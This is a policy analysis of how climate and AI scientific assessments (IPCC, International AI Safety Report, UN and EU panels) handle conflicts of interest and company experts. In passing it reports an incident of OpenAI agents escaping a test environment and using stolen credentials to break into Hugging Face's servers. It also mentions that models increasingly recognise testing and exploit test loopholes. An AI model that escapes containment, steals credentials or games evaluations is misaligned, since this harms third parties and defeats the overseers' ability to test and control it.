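# Conflicts of interest and company experts in scientific assessments of climate change and AI

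## Why company experts are a problem for assessments of AI

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research by appointed experts, written to inform governments. The experts judge what the evidence supports and identify where it is insufficient. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988. AI now has two counterparts. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in February 2026.

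Governments want such reviews because they cannot weigh the literature themselves, so they take much of the content on trust. It is harder to trust a review when an author earns a living from the thing under review. A conflict of interest is a present financial, professional or personal interest that could impair an expert's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. The interest need not do either, so a chemist employed by a pesticide maker has a conflict when a panel asks whether the pesticide is safe, even if the chemist's answer is honest and correct.

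Bias differs from a conflict of interest in that the person holds a strong view but does not stand to gain from it. A professor who has argued for ten years that AI will cause mass unemployment may well be biased on that question without having a conflict. A panel can balance the professor with someone who holds the opposite view, but balancing one company's employee with a rival company's is harder because both employers may want the same answer about regulation.

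### The ties that create a conflict

Salary is the most obvious financial tie between an expert and a company. A company-employed expert, whose main job is at a company that builds or sells what the panel is assessing, depends on that company for income and promotion. Shares tie an expert's wealth to the company's value, and people often keep them after they leave. A professor who once worked at an AI company may therefore have more money at stake in an assessment's conclusions than a junior engineer who works there today.

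Grants and donations are harder to see than employment. The money goes to a laboratory or institute, and a researcher there may never deal with the company but still know roughly where next year's budget comes from. Experts are company-linked if they work elsewhere but receive such funding, own shares in the company or earn consulting fees from it. A list of authors' employers will not reveal these links.

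A duty of confidentiality can also create a conflict of interest, even if no money changes hands. It can make the text worse even if it doesn't affect the expert's judgement. Suppose an author knows from work that a published figure is wrong but is not allowed to say so. The author can let the error stand or give some other reason for cutting the sentence. Disclosing the author's interests to the assessing body or the public does little to help, because readers learn that the author has to keep something confidential but not whether it affects a particular passage.

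### What the companies have

AI companies hold much of the information that an assessment of AI needs, so it would be hard to avoid conflicts of interest by choosing only authors with no ties to those companies. This would be more feasible in climate science, where scientists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, industry on its own built 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Academia built one, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two. OpenAI built or helped build 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so the list is not complete, but only a very different selection would change the overall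 pattern. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI companies.

These companies also publish less about their models than they once did. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the code used to train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters (the adjustable values that make up a model) several of the largest models have, the size of their training data or how long training took.

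AI researchers are less concentrated in industry than AI models are. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry produced 11.5%, though industry's share in the United States was about a quarter. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. A summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 22% more new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024 than in 2022, with the new graduates going into academia.

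None of this evidence measures where the leading researchers work, and the citation figures have two possible explanations. Company scientists may be doing less of the important research or publishing less of it. The growing secrecy about models makes the second explanation at least plausible. Either way, a panel can find plenty of university authors who know the literature. Authors who have worked with the strongest systems are harder to find, because the literature doesn't cover those systems.

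*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Ten days later, Anthropic gave figures for its own gap. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, an internal model from November scored 186.3 on the company's in-house capability index, while Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale, scored 179.4. By comparison, the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was under five points. A panel that relied on published tests of released models would therefore miss the companies' most capable models.

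AI companies sometimes give outside evaluators access to non-public information. Anthropic gave extensive access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster, which may be true. Even so, scientists writing a later assessment would have to cite METR's conclusions without being able to examine the redacted evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since said it will place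 evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access close to that of its own risk staff. The plan's value to later assessments will depend on what these evaluators can publish as much as on their access.

### One missing number

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) a developer uses to train a model, is an example of the difficulty. Legislators have used it to decide which models need special oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵.

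Most leading developers keep secret how much compute they use to train their models, so outsiders estimate it. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI may base its estimate on the hardware a developer used and how the developer used it, or count operations from the model's architecture and the quantity of training data. If it can do neither, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This last method overestimates compute when a company has found a more efficient way to train, because the company's model scores like one trained with more compute.

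Estimates like these are used in forecasts that an assessment would naturally quote. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said in an essay by its chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that outside estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

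At least one careful outsider, Vladimir Nesov, had to revise earlier figures. Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov roughly halved the estimate of the hardware involved and suspected that assumptions about numerical precision and how fully Anthropic used its chips were wrong.

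An assessment that used public estimates and went to press in November would have passed the error on to governments. It would also have misled them about the law by suggesting that a 10²⁶ threshold covers models that actually fall below it. An Anthropic employee among the authors could have prevented this with one sentence, if the company had allowed it.

The problem is that the correction comes from Anthropic, which benefits financially from a reputation for efficiency. Kaplan's essay was also part of an argument with OpenAI, whose chief scientist had proposed limits based on a different measure of training. However, Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*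 (2026). He also conceded that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to argue this way, and the statement is probably true.

The company's statement is still weak evidence. It covers "most" of the year's models without naming them, and Nesov pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. No outsider can check the statement against training records. The best an assessment could do is attribute the statement to the company, print it next to the independent estimates, and explain why they differ.

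This was not the first such correction. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a note from a writer who had published a piece about Claude Sonnet 3.7 and then heard from Anthropic that it did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. When a company corrects writers individually and only when it chooses to, everyone else is left with the old number.

### What an employee may say

Even if a company lets an employee serve on a panel, the employee still has to work out what is safe to say there. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how badly this can go.

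A dispute over AI risks at OpenAI began with an accident that the company revealed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), carried by ABC News.

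OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further detail. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their letter, the researchers also say they fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety within the company.

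Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to police them. The three people who lost their jobs worry about a chilling effect, but nobody has measured it so far. The case still matters to an assessing body because the employer decided both what counted as sensitive and, afterwards, whether its employees had handled it properly. OpenAI itself had invited METR to investigate, and a researcher who shares unpublished results with a UN body would have less protection than that invitation provided. The insiders in Mills's report spoke anonymously, which a journalist can accept but a panel with a public list of authors cannot.

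### Exclude, manage or consult

An assessing body can respond in three ways. It can exclude people with ties to the companies. It can admit them and manage the ties through disclosure and recusal, which means stepping aside from a particular discussion, text or decision because of an interest in it. Or it can let companies comment on drafts but have others write them. The IPCC and the UN Panel have mainly managed ties, and the Safety Report uses company staff as reviewers.

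The clearest case of exclusion in AI is the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, which the AI Act set up to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. Members should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and their declarations of interest are public. The panel's role is more enforcement than assessment. It can formally alert the EU's AI Office to a dangerous model, and an alert can lead to new legal duties for the company concerned, so the case for strict independence rules is stronger than it would be for a literature review.

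The Act also tells the AI Office to "actively manage" potential conflicts of interest. Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to this in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission. They argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to reach regulators indirectly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who said that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." They also warned that if the panel was not objectively impartial, companies would challenge its decisions in court and win.

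If company money has spread through the universities as far as the ICCL believes, excluding company staff leaves much of the influence in place, while excluding everyone the money has reached could leave too few experts. The ICCL did not expect a shortage, because it thought Europe's publicly funded academics would suffice. It suggested that any experts with conflicts of interest could join the Act's separate advisory forum. The ICCL appears to have been right about the supply of experts. The Commission announced on 1 June 2026 that it had recruited 60 independent experts, the most the rules allow, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

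Appointing experts to the EU panel does not give it access to companies' data, which it must request through a separate procedure. The member in charge of a task can ask for information from a company if at least a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and may refuse it. If it agrees, the Commission sends the company a formal demand, and only the members working on the task see the reply. Because a regulator can obtain information for it, the panel can manage without company experts. The IPCC, the Safety Report and the UN Panel have no such legal power, so if they exclude company experts, they must rely on what the companies choose to publish.

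The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science, medical and engineering academies, rejects fixed rules on conflicts of interest partly because they can exclude experts a panel needs. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, dated January 2026, observes that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts and that may bring the panel useful insight. What is unacceptable in one case may be "quite acceptable - and even desirable" in another, so the Partnership decides case by case. It relies heavily on the academy that nominates a candidate, because that academy knows the person best. The policy does not mention that the nominating academy also wants its candidate to get the seat. Case-by-case decisions depend on the judgement of the people making them, and without fixed rules an outsider has little to check those decisions against.

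If companies comment on an assessment but don't write it, the assessment could draw on their expertise and still have independent authors. This could work well for an error like the one about training compute, because the company can send a correction and the independent authors can decide what to do with it. But the authors may hear only about the errors that the company wants corrected.

A hypothetical safety researcher at a frontier AI company can serve as an example for comparing how the three bodies would act. She owns shares in the company, and her contract forbids her to reveal its unpublished results. She would like to help write an assessment's chapter on whether people can still catch a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out. The best data on that question come from her own tests of a model her employer has not released.

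## How the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy works

The IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after publishing four major assessments without one. The fourth, from 2007, had damaged its reputation by wrongly stating that the Himalayan glaciers could melt away by 2035. When critics challenged the claim in 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, at first strenuously denied that it was wrong, according to the BBC's *Climate panel signs off reforms*. Press reports also alleged that Pachauri's work for energy companies gave him a stake in climate policy.

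In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), came out that August and noted that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest or disclosure policy for its leaders, its authors or the staff who supported them. It recommended a "rigorous" policy covering all of them and suggested borrowing from the rules of the US National Research Council.

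The reviewers mentioned the questions about Pachauri's company roles but did not investigate them because that was beyond their mandate, so their report neither cleared him nor found against him. The Sunday Telegraph, which had printed some of the allegations, apologised to him the same month.

### How governments wrote the rules

Member governments run the IPCC, so they had to agree on the policy's wording, which they negotiated in Abu Dhabi in May 2011. In *33rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-33)* (2011), the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, describes a dispute over whether the policy should "manage" compromising situations or "eliminate" them. The final text uses "managed".

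Negotiators removed a line that would have made experts disclose their work on government delegations, after some delegates objected that many countries have few people who know both climate science and climate policy. The draft also covered spouses and young children, but several countries opposed any mention of personal relationships. Under the compromise, authors must disclose the finances of anyone with whom they have "a substantial business or relevant shared interest". Authors have to decide for themselves whether this includes, for example, a husband who owns oil shares.

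Governments left the procedures for a second meeting, in Kampala that November, where they decided who would judge the declarations. The InterAcademy Council had suggested a senior official. The drafters preferred five specialists in conflicts of interest (IPCC, *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy*, 2011). The IPCC's parent organisations, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, would have appointed them, giving the judges some independence from the IPCC. In the Kampala decisions (IPCC, 2011), governments instead created a Conflict of Interest Committee, which consists of the IPCC's own most senior elected leaders and two legal experts from the parent organisations. Three outside specialists formed an advisory group that could give opinions but not vote.

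Governments have since changed the disclosure form more than the rules. The first form had three yes-or-no questions. The advisory group proposed a more elaborate version, but in 2014 governments made only a small change. The 2016 revision, IPCC (2016), introduced a nine-part form and barred authors from starting work until someone had evaluated their answers. It also abolished the advisory group, so the policy no longer gives any role to specialists from outside the IPCC and its parent organizations. In 2024 governments revised the form again and removed a US$10,000 threshold from two questions. Until then, an author could leave out free office space or equipment worth less than that amount in a year.

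### Whom the policy covers and what counts as a conflict

The current policy, IPCC (2024), covers the IPCC's elected leaders and the professional staff of its technical support units. It also covers coordinating lead authors, who run each chapter; the lead authors under them; and review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with reviewers' comments. Secretariat staff follow the ethics rules of the IPCC's parent organisations.

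Contributing authors, who supply material to a chapter's lead authors, do not have to declare anything under the policy. The policy's drafters left them out because contributing authors have no decisive role in the writing. The policy also does not cover the people who review the report's drafts. Together these two groups far outnumber the authors it covers. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the 2007 assessment had more than 450 lead authors, 800 contributing authors and 2,500 expert reviewers.

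Under the policy, an interest that could impair objectivity or create an unfair advantage is a conflict only if it is current. A pending job application counts as current, but not a job an author might apply for one day. Past interests no longer count once they can't reasonably affect the author's behaviour. When the IPCC drafters compared policies in 2011, the World Health Organization was stricter and asked its experts about their employment and research funding over the previous four years.

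An author has a *potential* conflict if the circumstances could lead "a reasonable person" to question the author's objectivity. Authors must disclose any such circumstances, but many who have a potential conflict can still serve.

The policy describes a conflict of interest more narrowly when it distinguishes conflict from bias. In that passage, an author has a conflict if they "could secure a direct and material gain" from the conclusions of an IPCC report. A strong view without such a gain is only a bias, which the IPCC is supposed to handle by balancing the views on each author team. The guidance for the disclosure form joins the two descriptions with "and", so an interest is a conflict only if it both threatens objectivity and could bring a gain.

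The difference matters for company employees because a reasonable person could easily question whether an oil company's economist is objective about cutting oil use. It is much harder to show that the economist would gain directly from a chapter that has many authors and binds no government. Officials will therefore see many potential conflicts if they use the reasonable-person test, but very few actual ones if they look for direct gain.

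### What authors declare and who decides

Authors fill in a form declaring their jobs and consulting work, research funding, investments, patents and any testimony they are giving to courts or regulators. They also list unpaid roles, such as seats on the boards of advocacy groups, and name whoever pays for their travel to IPCC meetings. They may leave out pension funds and other diversified investments that they don't control. They update the form every year and must report any change promptly. Answering "yes" to a question on the form does not in itself disqualify an author.

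Authors decide which of their interests are significant and relevant enough to declare. The policy's drafters considered having people declare all their assets and letting someone else pick out the relevant ones. They thought this would be more thorough but also more invasive, and they worried that it would put off volunteers.

Each working group's bureau, the elected scientists who lead that part of the assessment, decides whether authors and review editors have conflicts of interest. The bureau also selects the authors, so it is checking its own choices. The policy's drafters gave it the task because it knows how its field works. An author who disagrees with a decision can ask the Conflict of Interest Committee to review it.

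That committee also reviews the IPCC's leaders for conflicts of interest. Some of those leaders are members of the committee, and most have colleagues on it. Members step out when their own case comes up. A leader can appeal an unfavourable decision to the full IPCC Bureau, which includes the committee's elected members. The arrangement is convenient for an organisation with a small staff, but the InterAcademy Council's reviewers had asked for something more rigorous.

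An author can resolve a conflict by giving up the interest, for example by selling shares, or by withdrawing from the discussions and decisions it affects. If neither is possible, the author cannot serve unless they can make "a unique contribution" and the IPCC can manage the conflict without harm to the report. Leaders cannot use this exception. For other authors, the working group's bureau should refer the case to the committee. If the committee agrees, it must publish the conflict and its reasons for letting the author stay.

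The policy requires the IPCC to make a conflict public only in this situation. Everything else on the forms is confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the end of the assessment the author worked on. When the drafters surveyed other policies, Britain's Royal Society, by contrast, let members of the public read its experts' declarations by appointment. Readers of an IPCC report can usually find out where an author works, but they can't find out from the IPCC whether, for example, a university professor owns oil shares.

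### Authors chosen before the policy existed

The IPCC had already chosen who would write its Fifth Assessment Report when governments met in Abu Dhabi, and the delegates disagreed about how soon the new policy should apply. The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and others wanted a firm deadline of the IPCC's 35th session, in June 2012. Peru and others preferred "as soon as possible" because they feared that the IPCC would attract more criticism if it set a date and missed it, but the meeting adopted the firm deadline.

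The Kampala decisions then softened the policy by letting each working group keep its own interim arrangements for authors until the IPCC's executive committee decided otherwise. Working Group I, which covers the physical science, had issued guidance that expressly left out financial conflicts while it waited for the common policy. Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, had no disclosure form, and its authors disclosed their interests in private conversations with their chapter team and a member of staff.

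There was a reasonable case for patience, because the authors were volunteers who had signed up under different terms. But the Fifth Assessment was supposed to restore confidence after the glacier error, and they were already working on it. The policy seems to have reached them by March 2013, when the heads of the working groups were stressing the need for more detailed forms from them, according to a secretariat paper, IPCC (2016).

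### The Greenpeace author

Governments adopted the policy at the same Abu Dhabi session where they accepted a special report on renewable energy. Sven Teske, a lead author of the report, worked for Greenpeace, and his chapter drew on a scenario he had helped write for the organisation. The IPCC opened its press release by saying that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by mid-century, a figure from that scenario.

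Critics, including the blogger Steve McIntyre, complained that Teske, a campaigner, had assessed his own work and that the IPCC had then put it in the headline. The report's defenders replied that he was one of more than 120 authors and that the scenario was one of 164 examined. This is a fair answer about the report as a whole, but it doesn't explain as well why the press release gave the most attention to the most optimistic of the main scenarios.

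The new policy would probably not have kept Teske out. He would have had to declare his Greenpeace salary, but Greenpeace campaigns for renewable energy and doesn't sell it, so he had no obvious direct and material gain to make. A bureau could reasonably have called his position a bias and looked for authors to balance it. Working Group I's interim guidance had barred lead authors from sitting on the board of an advocacy group, but the final policy only requires authors to disclose such a seat.

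The better complaint was about authors assessing their own work. The InterAcademy Council had anticipated it, suggesting that the IPCC consider how far authors would be reviewing their own work or their employer's. The adopted policy has no rule about this. A strict rule would be difficult to apply, since the leading experts on a subject have usually written much of the literature, but the IPCC could at least have kept authors from drafting the passages that rank or feature their own results.

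### Authors from oil companies

In April 2017, 108 civil society organisations wrote to the IPCC about its forthcoming report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two of the report's authors worked for oil companies. The IPCC's *SR1.5 Final Author Teams* (2017) lists Haroon Kheshgi, of ExxonMobil's research and engineering company, as a lead author. He worked on the chapter about ways to cut emissions fast enough to limit warming to that level, and the US government had proposed him, according to Global Policy Forum's *Civil Society Letter to the IPCC Chair* (2017). The other was Mustafa Babiker, a Sudanese economist at Saudi Aramco.

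The organisations argued that both men's employers would lose profits if the world made the necessary cuts, and that selecting the men broke the IPCC's policy. They also complained that the IPCC had accepted none of the researchers nominated by independent civil society groups, as ETC Group's *Civil society* (2017) reported. The IPCC replied that it had passed the concerns to the responsible body and that appropriate action would follow, but both men remained authors.

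Babiker has since received a more senior role. Mathiesen (2025) reported in *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*, published in August 2025, that he would be a coordinating lead author of the IPCC's next assessment, after almost two decades at the company. According to illuminem's summary of the article, he will help lead a chapter on policies, governance and international cooperation. This case is harder to defend than the one in 2017. The policy requires the IPCC to consider how much influence a person has over the content, and a coordinating lead author has more than anyone else on the chapter. The subject is also closer to Saudi Aramco's business, because climate policies will largely determine how much oil the company can sell.

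The IPCC's defenders can cite the policy itself, which expects author teams to include people with different affiliations. The IPCC drafters also wrote that businesses should not be excluded. Oil companies employ people who know a great deal about energy markets and storing carbon underground. A company employee who wanted to slant a chapter would also have to get the text through the other authors and several rounds of review, and the IPCC publishes the review comments afterwards.

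These are good reasons to let a company employee take part despite a conflict, but they do not show that no conflict exists. The policy treats the two situations differently. The drafters expected business representatives with a conflict to be admitted under the exception for unique contributions, with the conflict and the reasons made public. The IPCC could have answered its critics in 2017 by publishing such a statement or by explaining why it saw no conflict, but it referred only to "appropriate action".

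### What the committee has found

The IPCC does not publish a tally of the conflicts it has found among its authors. Its Conflict of Interest Committee does report on its meetings, and it usually reports no conflicts. In March 2013 it reviewed 45 forms from the leadership and found no conflict, though it asked one person for more detail. In October 2015 it reviewed 87 forms from candidates for election and again concluded that there were no conflicts.

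The committee's members were unhappy with the information they had, because many candidates in 2015 had answered "No" to all three questions and written nothing else. The committee had to write to them for details and look through their CVs. The IPCC secretariat acknowledged that the process should not work this way, and the experience led to the longer form of 2016.

The committee spent much of its time in those years on government roles. It advised one of the IPCC's co-chairs not to negotiate for her country on topics she handled at the IPCC, and it had leaders sit apart from their national delegations when governments approved reports. So the process could change what people did even when the official number of conflicts was zero.

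In its latest report, from March 2026, the committee said it had reviewed 46 forms from the leadership and the working groups' own reports for 2025, and had identified no conflict of interest (IPCC, 2026). The working groups' reports cover the year in which Babiker became a coordinating lead author. His bureau may have concluded that a Saudi Aramco salary is not a direct and material gain from a chapter on climate policy, or it may have arranged a recusal and considered the matter resolved. Outsiders can't tell whether the IPCC resolved every conflict early or defined conflicts so narrowly that most didn't count, because the committee doesn't publish how many authors have sold shares, stepped aside from a discussion or withdrawn.

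### A company researcher under these rules

If an AI assessment used the IPCC's rules and considered the hypothetical safety researcher from a frontier AI company as a lead author, she would declare her salary, her shares and her knowledge of commercially valuable technology. No question deals directly with her duty of confidentiality, but she could mention it under the last heading, which covers anything else that others might see as affecting her independence.

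The bureau would then have to decide what she stands to gain. If her chapter concludes that people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, regulators may see less need for costly safeguards, which would benefit her company. A bureau that took the reasonable-person test seriously would see this as a problem. But if the bureau looked for a direct and material gain, it could decide, as the IPCC may have done with its oil company authors, that a single chapter would affect her pay and shares too indirectly to matter. She would then serve as an ordinary author, and readers would learn only her employer's name.

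If the bureau found a conflict, she could sell the shares but presumably would not give up her job. Recusal from every passage that affects her company would exclude her from most of the chapter. Her remaining option would be the exception for a unique contribution, and her best argument for it is the tests she has run on an unreleased model. But her contract forbids her to reveal the results, and the IPCC assesses published research, so she could not contribute them unless her employer agreed to publish the tests.

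She could take part more easily as a contributing author. She could send the lead authors a few paragraphs on the subject she knows best, and the policy would not require her to fill in a form.

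## How the International AI Safety Report uses company reviewers

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition of the Safety Report in February. None of its writers listed a frontier AI company as an employer, but 18 companies commented on a draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Who writes and who decides

A team of 33 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Two lead writers and three chapter leads ran the team. Another 24 researchers, mostly well-known professors such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, served as senior advisers. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gave technical feedback. The secretariat's staff came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

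Outside specialists read early drafts of individual parts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, the companies and a group of civil society organisations then reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

As Chair, Bengio almost certainly makes the final decisions about the report. The rules for the first report, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Those powers formally covered only the interim report of May 2024 and the full report of January 2025. The government intended to update the rules before any later report, but the only change logged on its rules page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), up to July 2025 is a new list of panel members.

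The 2026 edition says both that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the Chair's leadership and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), suggests that the Chair, Bengio, would prevail in a disagreement, because it gives him the job of selecting the writers, managing the drafting and setting the final scope.

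Under the 2024 rules, a member of the advisory panel who still disagreed with the near-final text could have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules gave companies no such right and did not mention company reviewers.

### Which companies review it

Companies were reviewing drafts by the January 2025 edition. The secretariat gathered comments on it from "global civil society and industry leaders", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Two shorter updates followed late that year. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian civil society and industry contributors to the second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025). One of them, Harmony Intelligence, is also on the 2026 list of company reviewers.

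The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which its predecessor covered, to concentrate on risks that arise in the most capable systems. This probably makes the companies more important as sources, because a university can study some of the omitted subjects, such as bias, in a released model without the developer's help.

The report lists 30 civil society reviewers and 18 companies. The two groups are not fully distinct, since the civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Five of the civil society organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, also had someone on the writing team, while none of the listed companies did.

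The industry list includes frontier AI companies, the consultancy Deloitte and the Rwandan firm Digital Umuganda, but not xAI or Alibaba. It is unclear from the acknowledgements whether those two companies declined or were not invited.

Bengio and colleagues also thank about 70 informal reviewers by name, without listing their employers. Counting only the 18 companies would miss one of these reviewers, James Manyika, whom Google hired as a senior vice-president in 2022.

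### What happens to a company's comment

Suppose the consolidated draft had repeated one of the outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute that the company later called too high, and Anthropic's reviewer had said the figure was wrong. The writers could ask for evidence, and if the company wouldn't publish any, they could keep the figure, remove it or print it with a warning. Bengio would decide if the writers disagreed.

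The finished edition names Anthropic as a reviewer without identifying who at Anthropic read the draft, which passages that person commented on or how the writers responded. It has no appendix of comments and replies. The IPCC publishes its review comments, so readers can look for changes that an oil company requested.

A company may correct an error more readily if its competitors and critics won't see the correspondence. But it can also use that privacy to ask for gentler wording about its safety record, and outsiders can't tell the two kinds of request apart.

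The UK government nevertheless claims on its page about the 2025 edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". In the same paragraph, it calls the industry's input valuable and says the writers included feedback "where needed". If they included any of the companies' comments, the companies influenced the content.

The claim is more plausible if "influence" means control. Companies had no vote or veto, and there is no evidence that any of them forced the writers to change anything. That is a real safeguard, and the 2026 edition's phrase "full discretion" describes it better. The government's claim about itself has a similar weakness, because ministers appointed the Chair and a government institute hosted the secretariat, which was responsible for coordinating edits after the advisory panel's feedback.

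### What readers can find out about the writers

The report's 33 writers come mostly from universities, think tanks and research nonprofits. Two, including the lead writer Stephen Clare, describe themselves as independent. None of the writers or the 24 senior advisers lists a frontier AI company as an affiliation.

The contributor list includes little more than names and institutions, so some writers could have links to companies without readers knowing. The lack of funding information matters most for writers from small research organisations, which depend on grants and contracts.

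The 2024 principles called for reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". But the rules contain no disclosure form, no definition of a conflict of interest and no procedure for recusal, and the 2026 edition's account of how it was made adds none. The writers may well have declared their interests privately to Bengio or the secretariat. If so, neither the declarations nor the standard for judging them is public. The IPCC also keeps its authors' disclosure forms confidential, but it publishes the questions on them.

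The Chair does not control who sits on the advisory panel, because governments nominate its members. Brazil chose a computer science professor and Canada its chief science adviser, according to the list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The rules don't stop a government from nominating a company executive. TechRound, a British technology news site, described panel member Hiroaki Kitano as Sony's chief technology officer in a 2024 article on the panel, and he is still in the author list of *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Sony is not a frontier AI company, and the panel only advises. But panel members had a guaranteed chance to put an objection on the record, which OpenAI did not have as a reviewer.

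### How company evidence gets in

Much of what the companies know reaches the Safety Report through their publications, mainly research papers and system cards. A system card describes a new model and the safety tests its developer has run.

For example, Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July. Each company based its decision largely on tests it had designed or commissioned and a danger threshold it had set, and explained the decision in its own documents.

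Anyone can confirm that the companies added safeguards and gave this reason, but it is harder to establish what the tests showed about the models. Developers withhold many of the details, partly because publishing a full set of test questions about making a pathogen would be dangerous. The phrase "could not rule out" can also describe anything from a model that nearly passed a demanding test to one that the company hadn't had time to test properly.

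The companies had little reason to exaggerate the danger, since safeguards cost money and annoy customers, although a reputation for building powerful models has commercial value. The greater risk to an assessment is that a company tests badly, finds nothing and releases its model as usual, because a finding like this one would not include that company.

The International AI Safety Report does warn that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This would be a problem even if every tester were independent. Readers also need to know who did the testing, and the edition's short statement of the biological finding leaves that out.

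The report's summary of cyberattacks is better in this respect, because it attributes the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI to "security analyses by AI companies". Only the companies could have produced most of that evidence, since they hold the records of what their customers do. Naming the source lets readers allow for the possibility that a company reports the attacks it caught and omits those it missed.

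### The Chair's contract and grant

Bengio does not work for an AI company and has warned for years about the dangers of what the companies are building. His case shows how the Safety Report's system handles ties other than a company salary.

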